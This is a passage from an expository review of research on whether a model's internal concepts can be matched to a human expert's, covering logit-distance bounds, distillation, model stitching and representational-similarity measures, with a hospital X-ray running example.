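In another, more encouraging experiment, the researchers trained networks of different widths on an artificial task with points in a plane. Wider networks tended to learn more similar representations, and their predictions were closer on a measure based on log probabilities. The researchers proved that closeness on this measure limits how different the representations can be, but the limit is only informative when the distance is below $1/(2m)$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions, that is 0.0005. Even the CIFAR-10 models, with two dimensions, weren't close enough for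 the limit to be informative.

### Measuring agreement by logit distance

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, studied a simpler measure. They shift each model's logits so that they average zero for every input, which doesn't change any probabilities. If $u(x)$ and $u'(x)$ are the two models' lists of shifted logits, the logit distance is

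$$d_{\text{logit}} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert u(x)-u'(x)\rVert^2}.$$

A difference in the score of a very unlikely label counts as much as the same difference for a likely one. A small logit distance guarantees similar representations:

$$m_{\text{CCA}} \ge 1-\frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{m\,\mu_m}$$

Here $m_{\text{CCA}}$ is the mean canonical correlation, and $\mu_m$ is the variance of the first model's logits in the direction where they vary least, among the $m$ directions available to them. If there are 10 dimensions and $\mu_m$ is 1, a squared logit distance of 0.5 guarantees a mean correlation of at least 0.95.

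The paper also gives a bound for concepts, which is closer to what an overseer needs. Suppose a linear probe on the first model gives a concept's exact probabilities. Then some linear probe on the second model comes within $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A\rVert^2 d_{\text{logit}}^2$ of those probabilities, measured by KL divergence. Here $A$ is a different matrix, which expresses the first probe in terms of the model's logits. $\lVert A\rVert$ is large when the concept depends on directions in the representation that barely affect the logits, so the guarantee is weakest for concepts that have little influence on the model's predictions.

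KL divergence can also control the logit distance if the models avoid extremely small probabilities. (A similar but weaker bound holds if only one of them does.) If both models give every label a probability of at least $t$, then

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log t)^2}{t}\,d_{\text{KL}}.$$

For $t = 0.00001$, the logarithm is about −11.5, its square is about 133, and the whole factor is about 53 million. At a KL divergence of 0.0001, the smallest in the simulation, the limit on the squared logit distance would be about 5,300. For the limit to be 0.5, the KL divergence would have to be about one hundred-millionth.

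A better proof wouldn't help much, because the researchers show that the dependence on $1/t$ is unavoidable apart from logarithmic terms. Large vocabularies also force $t$ to be small. With 50,000 tokens, $t$ is largest when the model treats every token as equally likely, and even then it is only 0.00002, which gives a factor of about 23 million.

### Students that learned the labels but lost the concepts

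Nielsen and colleagues tested the difference between the two measures with distillation, which trains a "student" network to copy the outputs of a "teacher". They trained some students to minimize the KL divergence from the teacher's predictions, and others to minimize either the absolute or the squared differences between their logits and the teacher's. They trained five teachers on each dataset and five students of each kind per teacher.

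The most revealing dataset is SUB, which contains synthetic images of 33 kinds of bird, each with one of 33 attributes, such as a particular crest colour. The teachers learned both the birds and the attributes. The researchers then used linear classifiers to test how well the attributes could be read from each network's final representation. Guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

| Network | Bird label correct | Attribute correct | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
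|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

An overseer who compared only the bird labels would have picked the KL student as the best copy, though its representation retained almost no linear information about the attributes. The researchers also varied the size of the students' representations from 2 to 10 dimensions. The KL students matched the teacher on birds at fairly small sizes, but did badly on attributes at every size.

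Unlikely labels probably explain the difference. When the teacher is nearly certain which bird it sees, a change in crest colour barely affects the probability of the top label, but it may change the scores of the other 32. A student that matches all the scores has to reproduce those changes, while a student trained on KL divergence has little reason to. (The attributes might still be present in the KL students in some nonlinear form, since the accuracy figures come from linear classifiers.)

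The pattern was the same but less pronounced on the other two datasets. On an artificial task with seven labels, every network was 99.9% accurate. The mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.58 for the KL students and 0.999 for both kinds of logit student. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the students were 48–49% accurate and the teacher 54%. The correlation was 0.52 for the KL students and about 0.77 for both kinds of logit student.

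On the bird images and the artificial task, the logit students also ended up with a *lower* KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimize it. The KL students were therefore worse copies by both measures, and the experiments don't compare students with the same KL divergence. These experiments are good evidence that matching labels doesn't preserve concepts, but the evidence that a very small KL divergence isn't enough to preserve them comes mainly from the permuted clusters.

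Copying every logit can also be a mistake. A teacher's scores for very unlikely labels may be mostly noise, and a student trained to minimize logit distance will learn that noise. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between preserving the teacher's representation and ignoring labels that don't matter.

### Applying the results to a human and a model

These network results all concern the last representation before the output. Nielsen and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that extending them to earlier layers would first require identifiability results for those layers, which remain an open problem. But safety probes often read earlier layers, as Google's cyber-misuse probes and most of the MedCLIP probes do.

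The two models also have to belong to the same family and use the same set of labels, and most of the theorems require representations of the same size. Image classifiers with few classes often have more dimensions than labels, in which case they don't meet the diversity condition. Language models usually do meet it, but the distillation experiments didn't include any.

The 2026 paper acknowledges that other researchers have found linear similarity between networks after ordinary training, even though the KL bound is too weak to explain it. Something about how networks learn, perhaps early in training, may make their representations more alike than the theorems require.

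More importantly, neither paper studies humans. We have no reason to think a doctor's probabilities come from multiplying a vector for the film by a vector for each diagnosis, so linear identifiability doesn't apply to a doctor and a model. Even if it did, the overseer couldn't measure the logit distance, because the doctor would have to distinguish a one-in-a-million diagnosis from a one-in-a-billion one, and few people could do that reliably.

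An overseer could still use logit distance to compare two models. Suppose a hospital has tested a linear probe for collapsed lungs against its doctors' judgements, and the supplier then releases a new version of the model. If both versions meet the theorems' conditions and their logits are close on the hospital's own films, the bound for concepts gives some assurance that the new version also has a linear probe for collapsed lungs. The hospital would still have to fit that probe, and the assurance would cover only films like the ones it had compared.

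## Evidence from joining two networks together

The theorems give little information about what a translation between two networks looks like. Researchers can search for a translation directly by attaching the early layers of one network to the late layers of another and checking whether the combination works. This technique, called *stitching*, became a popular source of evidence that different networks learn the same things, but recent experiments have weakened that interpretation.

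### How stitching works

Stitching starts with two trained networks, such as two image classifiers. The *sender* supplies the early layers and the *receiver* supplies the late ones. For an image $x$, let $a(x)$ be the sender's representation at the layer where the researchers cut it, and let $b(x)$ be the receiver's representation at its own cut. The rest of the receiver is a function $r$, so the intact receiver's answer is $r(b(x))$. The researchers then do the following:

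1. They freeze both pieces, so that training can't change them.
2. They insert a small map $T$, which turns the sender's representation into one of the right size for the receiver.
3. They train only $T$.
4. They compare the accuracy of the joined network, whose answer is $r(T(a(x)))$, with the accuracy of the intact receiver.

If the receiver is 95% accurate and the joined network is 93% accurate, joining them has lowered accuracy by two percentage points. The map is usually linear, apart from an added constant. A more powerful map could learn the task by itself, and the result would then provide little evidence about either network.

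There are two main ways to train the map, which *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) calls task loss matching and direct matching. A *task-trained* map is optimized to make the joined network's answers as accurate as possible, judged against either the correct labels or the receiver's own answers. A *matched* map is optimized to bring $T(a(x))$ as close as possible to $b(x)$, without using the answers.

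If a task-trained map reproduces the receiver's answers throughout a domain D, those answers can be computed from the sender's representation, and the overseer can run the map as a translation. But this translation covers only the receiver's final answers. A good matched map also translates the receiver's internal representation. If a linear probe with weights $w$ reads a concept from $b(x)$, a probe with weights $T^\top w$ and an adjusted constant will give approximately the same output from $a(x)$.

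### Early evidence for shared representations

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015. According to *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024), Csiszárik's team and Bansal's team (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak) each showed in 2021 that networks trained on the same task in different ways could be joined with little loss of accuracy. Bansal's team proposed the "Anna Karenina" hypothesis that all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations. When they also tried senders with untrained, random weights, accuracy fell as they moved the cut deeper into the network, which suggested that the map alone didn't explain the accuracy of the joined networks.

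If the hypothesis were true, premise 2 would be fairly safe for two networks that do the same job well. But Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2022), in *Model Stitching*, reported that they could join layers from very different depths and still get high accuracy, even though researchers generally think early and late layers do different work.

### Colours, digits and random noise

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, joined networks they had trained to use different information. They added coloured backgrounds to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the main version, every 0 was on red, every 1 on green, and so on, so either the colour or the shape was enough to identify the digit. They trained the receiver on digits with randomly coloured backgrounds, where only the shape was useful. One sender learned from images where only the colour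 was useful, and another learned from plain coloured patches with no digits.

The receiver alone was correct on 97.8% of the main images. Accuracy was 99.9% with either colour-trained sender attached at the earliest cut. By the usual standard, a network that relies on colour therefore counts as fully compatible with one that relies on shape.

This verdict is correct in one sense. "Red background" and "zero" cover the same cases in these images, just as "has a heart" and "has a kidney" do in healthy vertebrates, so each can be translated into the other. The stitch doesn't show that the two concepts would cover different cases if someone repainted the background.

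The colour-trained senders could also have kept some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained and tested the map on plain coloured patches, with a receiver trained only on greyscale digits. The joined network was 100% accurate at every cut. They then replaced the sender with random vectors, one for each of ten classes, and made thousands of slightly different copies of each. The receiver could sort these too. Finally, they cut a digit classifier in two and rejoined it using shifted labels, so that "1" counted as the right answer for a picture of a 0. This also worked, at least at the later cuts.

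Their explanation is that stitching needs little more than well-separated clusters. If the sender puts each class in its own region, the map can move each region to where the receiver gives the required answer. In one test, widening the clusters of random vectors reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 96.0%.

When the map is trained on the shifted labels, the rejoined network disagrees with the original about nearly every picture, yet the stitch counts as a success because the researchers chose those labels. A successful stitch therefore doesn't even establish premise 1. An overseer can avoid this particular problem by training the map to reproduce the receiver's own answers on D.

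Smith and colleagues repeated the exercise with larger networks. "Stylized" images are photographs altered so that local texture no longer indicates the object, which makes a network rely more on shape. The birdsong network classifies pictures of sound recordings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the cuts.

| Sender | Receiver | Cut before third block | Cut before final layer | Receiver alone |
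|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Stylized images | 61.5 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized images | Photographs | 17.6 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| Photographs (10 classes) | Birdsong | 25.0 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Random clusters | Photographs | 96.6 | 100 | 76.1 |

The birdsong stitch beat its baseline only when the cut came just before the final layer, which is less surprising than it looks. At that cut, the rest of the receiver is a single matrix $W$, and the joined network computes $WTa(x)$. If the rows of $W$ are linearly independent, we can choose $T$ to make $WT$ any matrix of the right size, so the joined network can be any linear classifier on the sender's representation, whatever the receiver learned. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) proves a general version of this for squared error. The results with random clusters are stronger evidence against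 stitching, because they also held at earlier cuts.

Untrained senders are a useful control, though they don't always expose a misleading stitch. In the experiment with coloured patches, an untrained sender also scored 100%, because even random layers give different colours different representations. That stitch therefore gave no evidence about what the trained sender had learned. Smith and colleagues also joined the digit receiver to its own early layers, and its accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.5%, so even a small map can itself contribute to the accuracy.

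### Matching the representations instead

Balogh and Jelasity ran a basic test of both kinds of map on ten ResNets and ten vision transformers they had trained, two common designs of image network. For each layer, they used stitching accuracy to find the most similar layer in the same network, which should be the layer itself. With task-trained maps, this method found the correct layer 64% of the time for the ResNets and 24% of the time for the transformers. With matched maps, it always did.

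A harder test is to use the maps to find the corresponding layer in another network of the same design. For ResNets, task-trained maps succeeded 35% of the time and matched maps 66%. For transformers, neither kind did much better than the 8% expected from guessing.

To find out why task-trained maps did so badly, Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to recognize representations unlike those the receiver normally produces. In most cases the detectors could separate the maps' output from normal representations almost perfectly. The maps had found unusual inputs that happened to make the receiver give the right label. A probe fitted to the receiver's normal representations may not work on such inputs, so the overseer can't assume that a task-trained map preserves any concept except the label.

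Balogh and Jelasity still consider task-trained stitching suitable for showing that two networks differ, because if it fails, even a very permissive method couldn't join them. Smith and colleagues are more sceptical, because a failed stitch may only mean that training didn't find a good map. They used the same untuned training settings for all the larger networks.

A close match between representations does guarantee a working stitch. Let $\delta^2$ be the average squared distance between $T(a(x))$ and $b(x)$ for the best linear map. Let $\kappa$ be the largest factor by which the rest of the receiver can magnify a difference between two inputs. If $R$ is the receiver's mean squared error and $R_{\text{stitch}}$ is the error of the best stitch, the bound that Insulla and colleagues prove is equivalent to

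$$\sqrt{R_{\text{stitch}}} \le \sqrt{R} + \kappa\delta.$$

With $R = 0.04$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 1$, the stitched error is at most 0.09. With $\kappa = 10$, the limit rises to 1.44. For an answer coded as 0 or 1, that limit is higher than the error from always answering 0.5, so the guarantee is useful only when the late layers don't amplify small differences much. The proof relates $\delta$ to kernel alignment, a score for comparing the geometry of two representations. The converse doesn't hold, since two networks can be easy to stitch even when their representations match poorly.

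### Images that one network can't tell apart

The translation that premise 2 requires exists exactly when any two situations with the same value of the model's latent also have the same value of the human latent. We can therefore look for counterexamples, which are pairs of situations that the model represents identically but the human represents differently.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, apply this idea to pairs of networks. For each training photograph, they adjust an image of random noise until the sender's representation of it nearly matches that of the photograph. The receiver may respond to the two images quite differently. They train the map on the artificial images, using the receiver's responses to them as the target, and then measure agreement with the receiver on ordinary photographs. If the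 receiver treats an artificial image matched to a cat photograph as noise, the map learns to turn the sender's representation of a cat into the receiver's representation of noise, and agreement falls.

They stitched four senders into one receiver trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The senders were the receiver itself, a copy trained from different random weights, a network that first learned without labels, and a network trained on photographs with an added coloured pixel that indicated the class. With ordinary stitching, all four senders agreed closely with the receiver at the deeper cuts, including the sender that relied on the pixel. With the artificial images, that sender's agreement quickly dropped to chance, while the other three declined more gradually.

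The test works only if the training target is the receiver's responses to the artificial images. When the researchers used the original class labels instead, the pixel-trained sender again looked compatible.

Earlier stitching results had suggested that ordinary networks are similar to "robust" ones, which have learned to withstand small, deliberate changes to an image. But the artificial images showed clear differences between the two kinds, and pairs of robust networks were the most similar.

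An image adjusted from random noise probably lies outside any domain a hospital would choose. A failure on such images doesn't refute a translation within D, but it suggests that the two networks depend on different cues that happen to occur together in D. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an independent measure of true similarity to check the method against, and they tested only image classifiers. One version of the test also failed to show that a large transformer was compatible with itself.

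### Why direction matters

Each layer of a network maps the representation before it to the one after it. The reverse map may not exist, because a layer can discard information. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove more generally that a perfect stitch exists exactly when the sender's representation contains all the information about the answer that the receiver's does, provided that the receiver makes the best possible use of its representation and the map can be any function. Researchers therefore need a stitch in each direction to show that two representations contain the same information about the answer.

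They trained maps in both directions for 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 networks. Many pairs gave similar results in both directions, but for a substantial number the two results were far apart. All the networks were image classifiers, and the layers in each pair came from the same general type of architecture.

Premise 2 requires only the stitch in which the model is the sender. A stitch in the other direction would show that the model's answers can be computed from whatever stands in for the doctor, which the overseer doesn't need to know.

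The result also concerns only information about the chosen answer. Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two representations have the same information about a detailed question, they also have the same information about any coarser question whose answer follows from it, but the reverse does not hold. In tests with 100 kinds of object that fall into 20 broader groups, similarity was almost always higher for the broader groups. An overseer should therefore test a stitch on the most detailed questions in D. A stitch tested only on whether a lung has collapsed may pass but lose the size of the collapse, which would answer both questions.

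### Exchanging part of a representation

Ordinary stitching replaces the receiver's whole representation, which leaves two loopholes. The map can draw on activity that has no effect on the sender's behaviour. It also needs only one input that produces each required answer, so it can ignore the natural variation in the receiver's representations.

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, describes a stricter method. It rotates each network's representation to isolate the part that affects behaviour in a few dimensions. It then transfers only that part from one network to the other and checks whether the receiving network behaves as the transferred information implies. The method tests transfers in both directions and within each network.

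Most of the experiments use small networks that count. A network reads up to 20 symbols and must then produce the same number of response symbols. Stitching worked almost perfectly between two such networks even when the map could carry only two dimensions, while Grant's method needed about four. Information about the count also transferred poorly between networks that had learned different counting tasks, such as giving the number's remainder after division by 4. So the networks didn't share a single concept of "number" across tasks.

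Joining two networks together comes closer to testing the third strength of match, the same response to intervention. The experimenter sets a latent's value in one network using its value in the other, and both networks must treat that value the same way. However, only the interventions the experimenter tries count as evidence, and Grant notes that the method can't guarantee that no irrelevant activity is transferred too.

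Grant also tried the method on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, using versions trained to be toxic or non-toxic. Behaviour transferred better between two toxic versions than between a toxic and a non-toxic one, but it didn't transfer significantly better between two non-toxic versions. The method isn't yet a reliable way to recognize a toxic model.

### A stand-in for the doctor

Stitching a model into a doctor would require writing a pattern of activity into the doctor's brain and seeing what the doctor concludes. Recording brain activity is much easier. Grant mentions work by Sexton and Love, who fed transformed brain recordings into a trained vision model, but premise 2 needs a transfer in the opposite direction, from model to brain.

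Researchers can fit a matched map from a model's representation to brain recordings, but they can't check that the map would produce the right behaviour. Grant developed a variant for networks that people can record from but not alter. It did better than stitching in simulations that used an artificial network in place of the brain. Confirming it on a real brain would still require a way to stimulate the brain.

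The practical alternative is to train a network to reproduce the doctor's judgements on D and use it as a stand-in. Translations can be chained. If the stand-in differs from the doctor on 3% of films, and a stitch from the medical model differs from the stand-in on 2%, the stitch differs from the doctor on at most 5%.

That calculation covers the doctor's answers, which the overseer could have measured without a stand-in. To conclude anything about the doctor's *concept*, the overseer needs evidence that the stand-in shares it, which is premise 2 applied to a different network. If the stand-in and the medical model both learned from films where most collapsed lungs had a chest drain, both might rely on the drain, and the stitch between them could still be perfect.

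Smith and colleagues' random backgrounds suggest a better way to build a stand-in. A hospital could train it on films where drains are equally common with and without a collapsed lung, so that drains don't help predict the diagnosis. This would require accurate drain labels, which Pedersen and colleagues found lacking in the NIH data. The method would also remove only the shortcuts that somebody had thought of. And since a colour-trained sender worked with a shape-trained receiver, a medical model that relies on drains might still pass an ordinary stitching test. The hospital would need artificial images or partial exchanges to detect that reliance, and so far researchers have tested these mainly on small image classifiers and counting tasks.

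## Evidence from comparing the geometry of representations

Researchers can't stitch a model to a doctor, but they can ask the doctor which films look alike and compare the answers with similarities computed from a network's representations. Geometry is therefore the only one of the three main kinds of evidence (the others are stitching and probes) that directly compares a person's own representations with a network's.

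### The main measures and what they ignore

Suppose two systems represent the same $n$ items. Let $X$ be a table with one row per item, containing the first system's representation of it, and let $Y$ be the corresponding table for the second system. The rows of $X$ and $Y$ can have different lengths. We shift every column so that it averages zero. There are four common ways to compare the tables:

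- *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) lists the distance between every pair of items in each system and correlates the two lists: $\text{corr}(d^X_{ij},\, d^Y_{ij})$ over all pairs $i<j$.
- *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) does something similar with inner products instead of distances:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle XX^\top,\, YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert}$$

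- *Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds the weighted sum of $X$'s columns and the weighted sum of $Y$'s columns that correlate most strongly, $\rho_1=\max_{a,b}\text{corr}(Xa, Yb)$. It then looks for further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The average of all the $\rho$ values is the mean canonical correlation.
- *Procrustes distance* rotates one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the gap that remains: $\min_Q \lVert X-YQ\rVert^2$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection. Researchers often scale both sets to the same size first.

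Rotating a representation changes none of these scores. Changing its overall size doesn't affect RSA, CKA or CCA either, and adding a constant to every distance doesn't affect RSA. CCA is the most permissive, because it is unchanged by any invertible linear map, including one that magnifies a barely detectable direction until it is as large as the strongest. This makes CCA useless when there are few items. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) cites a result by Kornblith and others for representations with at least as many numbers per item as there are items. If the rows are also linearly independent, any measure that is unchanged by every invertible linear map gives every pair of these representations the same score. A hospital that used CCA to compare two 4,096-number layers on 1,000 films would then get a perfect score whatever the networks had learned.

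A fifth measure, *neighbour overlap*, is the average share of an item's $k$ nearest neighbours that are the same in both systems. It does not measure how far away the neighbours are.

### Four films and a missing concept

A model can get a perfect RSA score and still lack a concept altogether. Suppose two systems represent four chest X-rays as follows:

| Film | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
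| Healthy adult | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Adult with a collapsed lung | (0, −1, 0) | 0 |
| Healthy child | (4, 0, 1) | 4 |
| Child with a collapsed lung | (4, 0, −1) | 4 |

In system A, adding the second and third numbers gives 1 for a healthy patient and −1 for a collapsed lung, so a linear probe can read the diagnosis perfectly. System B records only the patient's age group.

In A, the squared distance is 4 between two films from the same age group and 18 between films from different age groups. In B, these distances are 0 and 16. The distances in A and B each take only two values, in the same pattern, so they correlate perfectly and RSA is 1. Mean canonical correlation is also 1, because B's only number is a linear function of A's. Neighbour overlap for $k=1$ is 1 because every film's nearest neighbour is the other film from the same age group.

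CKA is slightly lower, at 0.985, but it would be 0.9996 if the age groups were 10 units apart instead of 4. Procrustes distance comes closest to detecting the problem, at 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 2 (after scaling both sets to the same size). If A is the doctor and B is the model, premise 2 fails for "collapsed lung", because no function can recover the diagnosis from B.

The trick works because the distances match only after we rescale them and add a constant. If they were exactly equal, a rotation would turn one set of points into the other, so neither system could be missing anything about these four films that the other has. Even then, the systems might respond differently to a chest drain, which none of the films shows.

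### People and models on the same objects

Much of the evidence about people comes from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 everyday objects. Participants see three objects and pick the odd one out. The similarity of two objects is how often participants pick neither of them, averaged over many third objects. The public dataset contains about 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people. A random guess matches a person's choice 33% of the time. Because people disagree, even an ideal predictor would match about 67% of the time.

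An odd-one-out choice has no later outcome to check, so it isn't an observable and can't establish premise 1. It is still relevant to premise 2, because it depends on which properties of the objects the person or model uses to compare them.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, simulated odd-one-out choices for an image classifier called VGG-16. For each of 20 million image triplets, they found the two images with the most similar representations in the classifier's second-to-last layer and counted the third as the odd one out. They then described the human choices and the network's choices with about 70 dimensions each, such as "food-related" or "round". The overall correlation between the human and network similarity tables was 0.55. Correlations for individual dimensions reached 0.80 in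 a few cases and declined gradually across the rest.

Even strongly correlated dimensions differed on some objects. Some animals that scored high on a human dimension for animals scored very low on the network's counterpart, while cages and mesh scored high. Cages often appear in photographs of animals, much as drains appear in X-rays of collapsed lungs, so this may be another shortcut. The network's "string" dimension also included thin, curvy things other than string.

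Mahner and colleagues had already examined the network's dimensions with standard interpretability tools. Heat maps highlighted sensible parts of the images, and artificial images generated to maximize a dimension matched the label people had given it. The mismatches became clear only when the researchers looked for images that scored high for people and low for the network, or the reverse. An overseer who relied only on the heat maps and generated images could easily think premise 3 was satisfied. The network and the human participants also often chose the same odd one out for different reasons, with people relying more on what an object is and the network more on how it looks.

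Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the same 4.7 million triplets to two early chatbots. ChatGPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the objects, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs. The researchers summarized each model's choices with 66 dimensions, the same number as for people. Of these, 31 of ChatGPT's and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with at least one human dimension. This threshold is generous, since two dimensions correlated at 0.4 share only 16% of their variance.

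Neither model had dimensions for particular colours such as red or black, even though Gemini had seen the pictures. Other human dimensions were split or partly merged. The human "fluid-related" dimension corresponded to two of Gemini's, one for containers and one for fluids, while "animal-related" and "disgusting" partly merged into "insect-related". Condensation theorists hope for roughly this pattern, in which each concept in one system corresponds to a few in the other.

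These results describe the models' answers, which can be more humanlike than their internal representations. Du and colleagues also tested Qwen2-VL, an open model whose internals they could read. Similarities based on its choices correlated 0.70 with people's, but distances in the last layer of its image-processing branch correlated only 0.42.

The study also used RSA to test how well each set of dimensions matched patterns of brain activity in scans of people looking at natural scenes. Gemini's dimensions did about 85% as well as those based on human choices, and ChatGPT's about 60%. When the study instead used regression to predict the activity at each point in the brain, Gemini's dimensions did nearly as well as the human ones, and ChatGPT's about 90% as well. How brain-like a model appears relative to human judgements therefore depends heavily on the measure.

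THINGS mixes easy and hard comparisons. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces Levels, a new set of human choices that separates three kinds of comparison. The table shows how often image models picked the answer that most people gave.

| Kind of triplet | Models before tuning | Models after tuning | Agreement among people |
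|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Three items from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two items from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

(Models can exceed the agreement among people because the majority answer is more predictable than any one person's.)

The worst model did barely better than guessing on broad comparisons. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives an example in which most people pick the starfish as the odd one out from a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most vision models pick the cat, because they rely more on features such as background colour and texture. One of the classifiers represented lizards as similar to certain plants for a similar reason. Two much larger models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better image models or slightly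 better.

The same network can therefore match people well on one kind of question and badly on another, even when the objects are the same. This supports defining a domain by its questions as well as its situations. An overseer who tested only the third kind of triplet could conclude that a model's categories matched people's, and then be surprised when it generalized from lizards to ferns.

Training data also affects how closely a model's representations match people's. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that classifiers trained on the ImageNet photographs made many errors even on triplets where people's choices are very consistent, while models trained on images with text made almost none. But training on text alone has limits. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared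 people's and language models' representations of about 4,442 words and found that they did not match for features tied to the senses and to movement.

### A low score doesn't rule out a translation

The middle column of the Levels table comes from a tuning method that began with a large image model called SigLIP. The researchers froze the model and trained only a small linear map on top of it, using the THINGS choices. The mapped representations matched 61.7% of the test choices, which is about 85% of the way from guessing to the limit set by human disagreement. (They then used this combination to generate millions of artificial choices and trained other models on those.)

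Since the model was frozen, its representations must already have contained most of the information needed to predict people's choices, in a form that a linear map could extract. Premise 2 requires only a translation, so a low RSA or CKA score is weak evidence against it. People and models can weight the same properties differently, which changes the distances between their representations.

Even a person's own judgements may not fit any fixed set of distances. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's objection that human similarity judgements depend on context and on the order of comparison. People can judge A to be more like B than B is like A, whereas the distance between two points is the same in both directions.

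*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) used simulated odd-one-out experiments to test whether researchers can identify the right model of human behaviour after fitting each candidate to the data. According to its subtitle, the best-fitting model may not be the right one. So a good fit through a flexible map shows that a model contains the information, but it is weaker evidence that the model organizes the information as people do.

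### Do capable models converge?

If all capable models ended up with the same representation of the world, and people shared it, an overseer would hardly need to restrict claims to a domain. Huh and colleagues proposed a version of the first condition in 2024. Their *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* holds that as networks grow more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learned from pictures and another from text. As evidence, they showed that the more capable a language model was, the more its representations of captions resembled vision models' representations of the matching pictures.

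Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of this trend comes from the measures. Larger models have wider representations, and width raises some scores even when the representations are unrelated. For two unrelated tables of random noise with $n$ items and $d$ numbers per item, a short calculation gives a CKA of about $d/(d+n)$. At $d = 8n$, the highest ratio in these experiments, noise would score about 0.89. The effect is smaller for real representations, which vary mainly in a few directions. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best score among all pairs of layers, so larger models have more chances to get a high score by luck.

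The remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, recompute the best score, and repeat this many times. If $\tau$ is a score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, the calibrated version of an observed score $s$ is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures with captions. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which items are near each other, but found little evidence of convergence on the overall arrangement.

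Comparisons between language models also need to be checked against a baseline. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.612 between trained language models and 0.864 between untrained ones with random weights. The paper attributes the high untrained score to the models' shared architecture and concludes that training makes their representations less similar. An overseer who saw only the 0.612 might have concluded that the models had learned the same concepts.

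Even the agreement about neighbours depends on the number of items compared. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) tested much larger collections, of up to 15 million items. As the collection grew, an item's nearest neighbours in the vision model and in the language model became closer matches, but they were no longer the same items. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute this at least partly to the fixed number of neighbours, $k$. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of about 1,000 items, but only the closest 0.001% of a million, so the larger test requires agreement about much finer differences. When they increased $k$ in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed nearly stable for some kinds of representation.

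Shi and colleagues also dispute the claim that global convergence disappears. They show that calibrating the best score among all layers can remove a trend, because the best score expected by chance rises with the dimension of the representations. When they used a fixed layer, either the middle or final layer of the language models, calibrated CKA still rose with model size. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question.

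*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) offers a third position, which separates relations between items from exact distances. According to Shi and colleagues, it finds large-scale agreement in the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. But every such tree links each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of those that the vision and language models shared, so the tree adds little to a comparison of nearest neighbours.

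These studies mostly compare models with other models, but their results resemble the human ones. In both cases, agreement seems strongest for intermediate distinctions, such as dog versus cat, and weaker for very broad or very fine ones. The comparison is tentative because the measures differ.

Complete convergence among models still wouldn't establish premise 2 for an overseer. The models all learned from photographs and text that people chose to produce, so they could converge on the same shortcuts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also objects that similar internal structures don't settle what the structures represent. It connects this to the disjunction problem, the difficulty of explaining why a state that responds to two kinds of thing represents one of them rather than "either". A hundred classifiers could all have the same internal direction for "collapsed lung or chest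 drain", and their agreement would be no reason to interpret that direction as "collapsed lung".

### Whether a model's mistakes follow a human hierarchy

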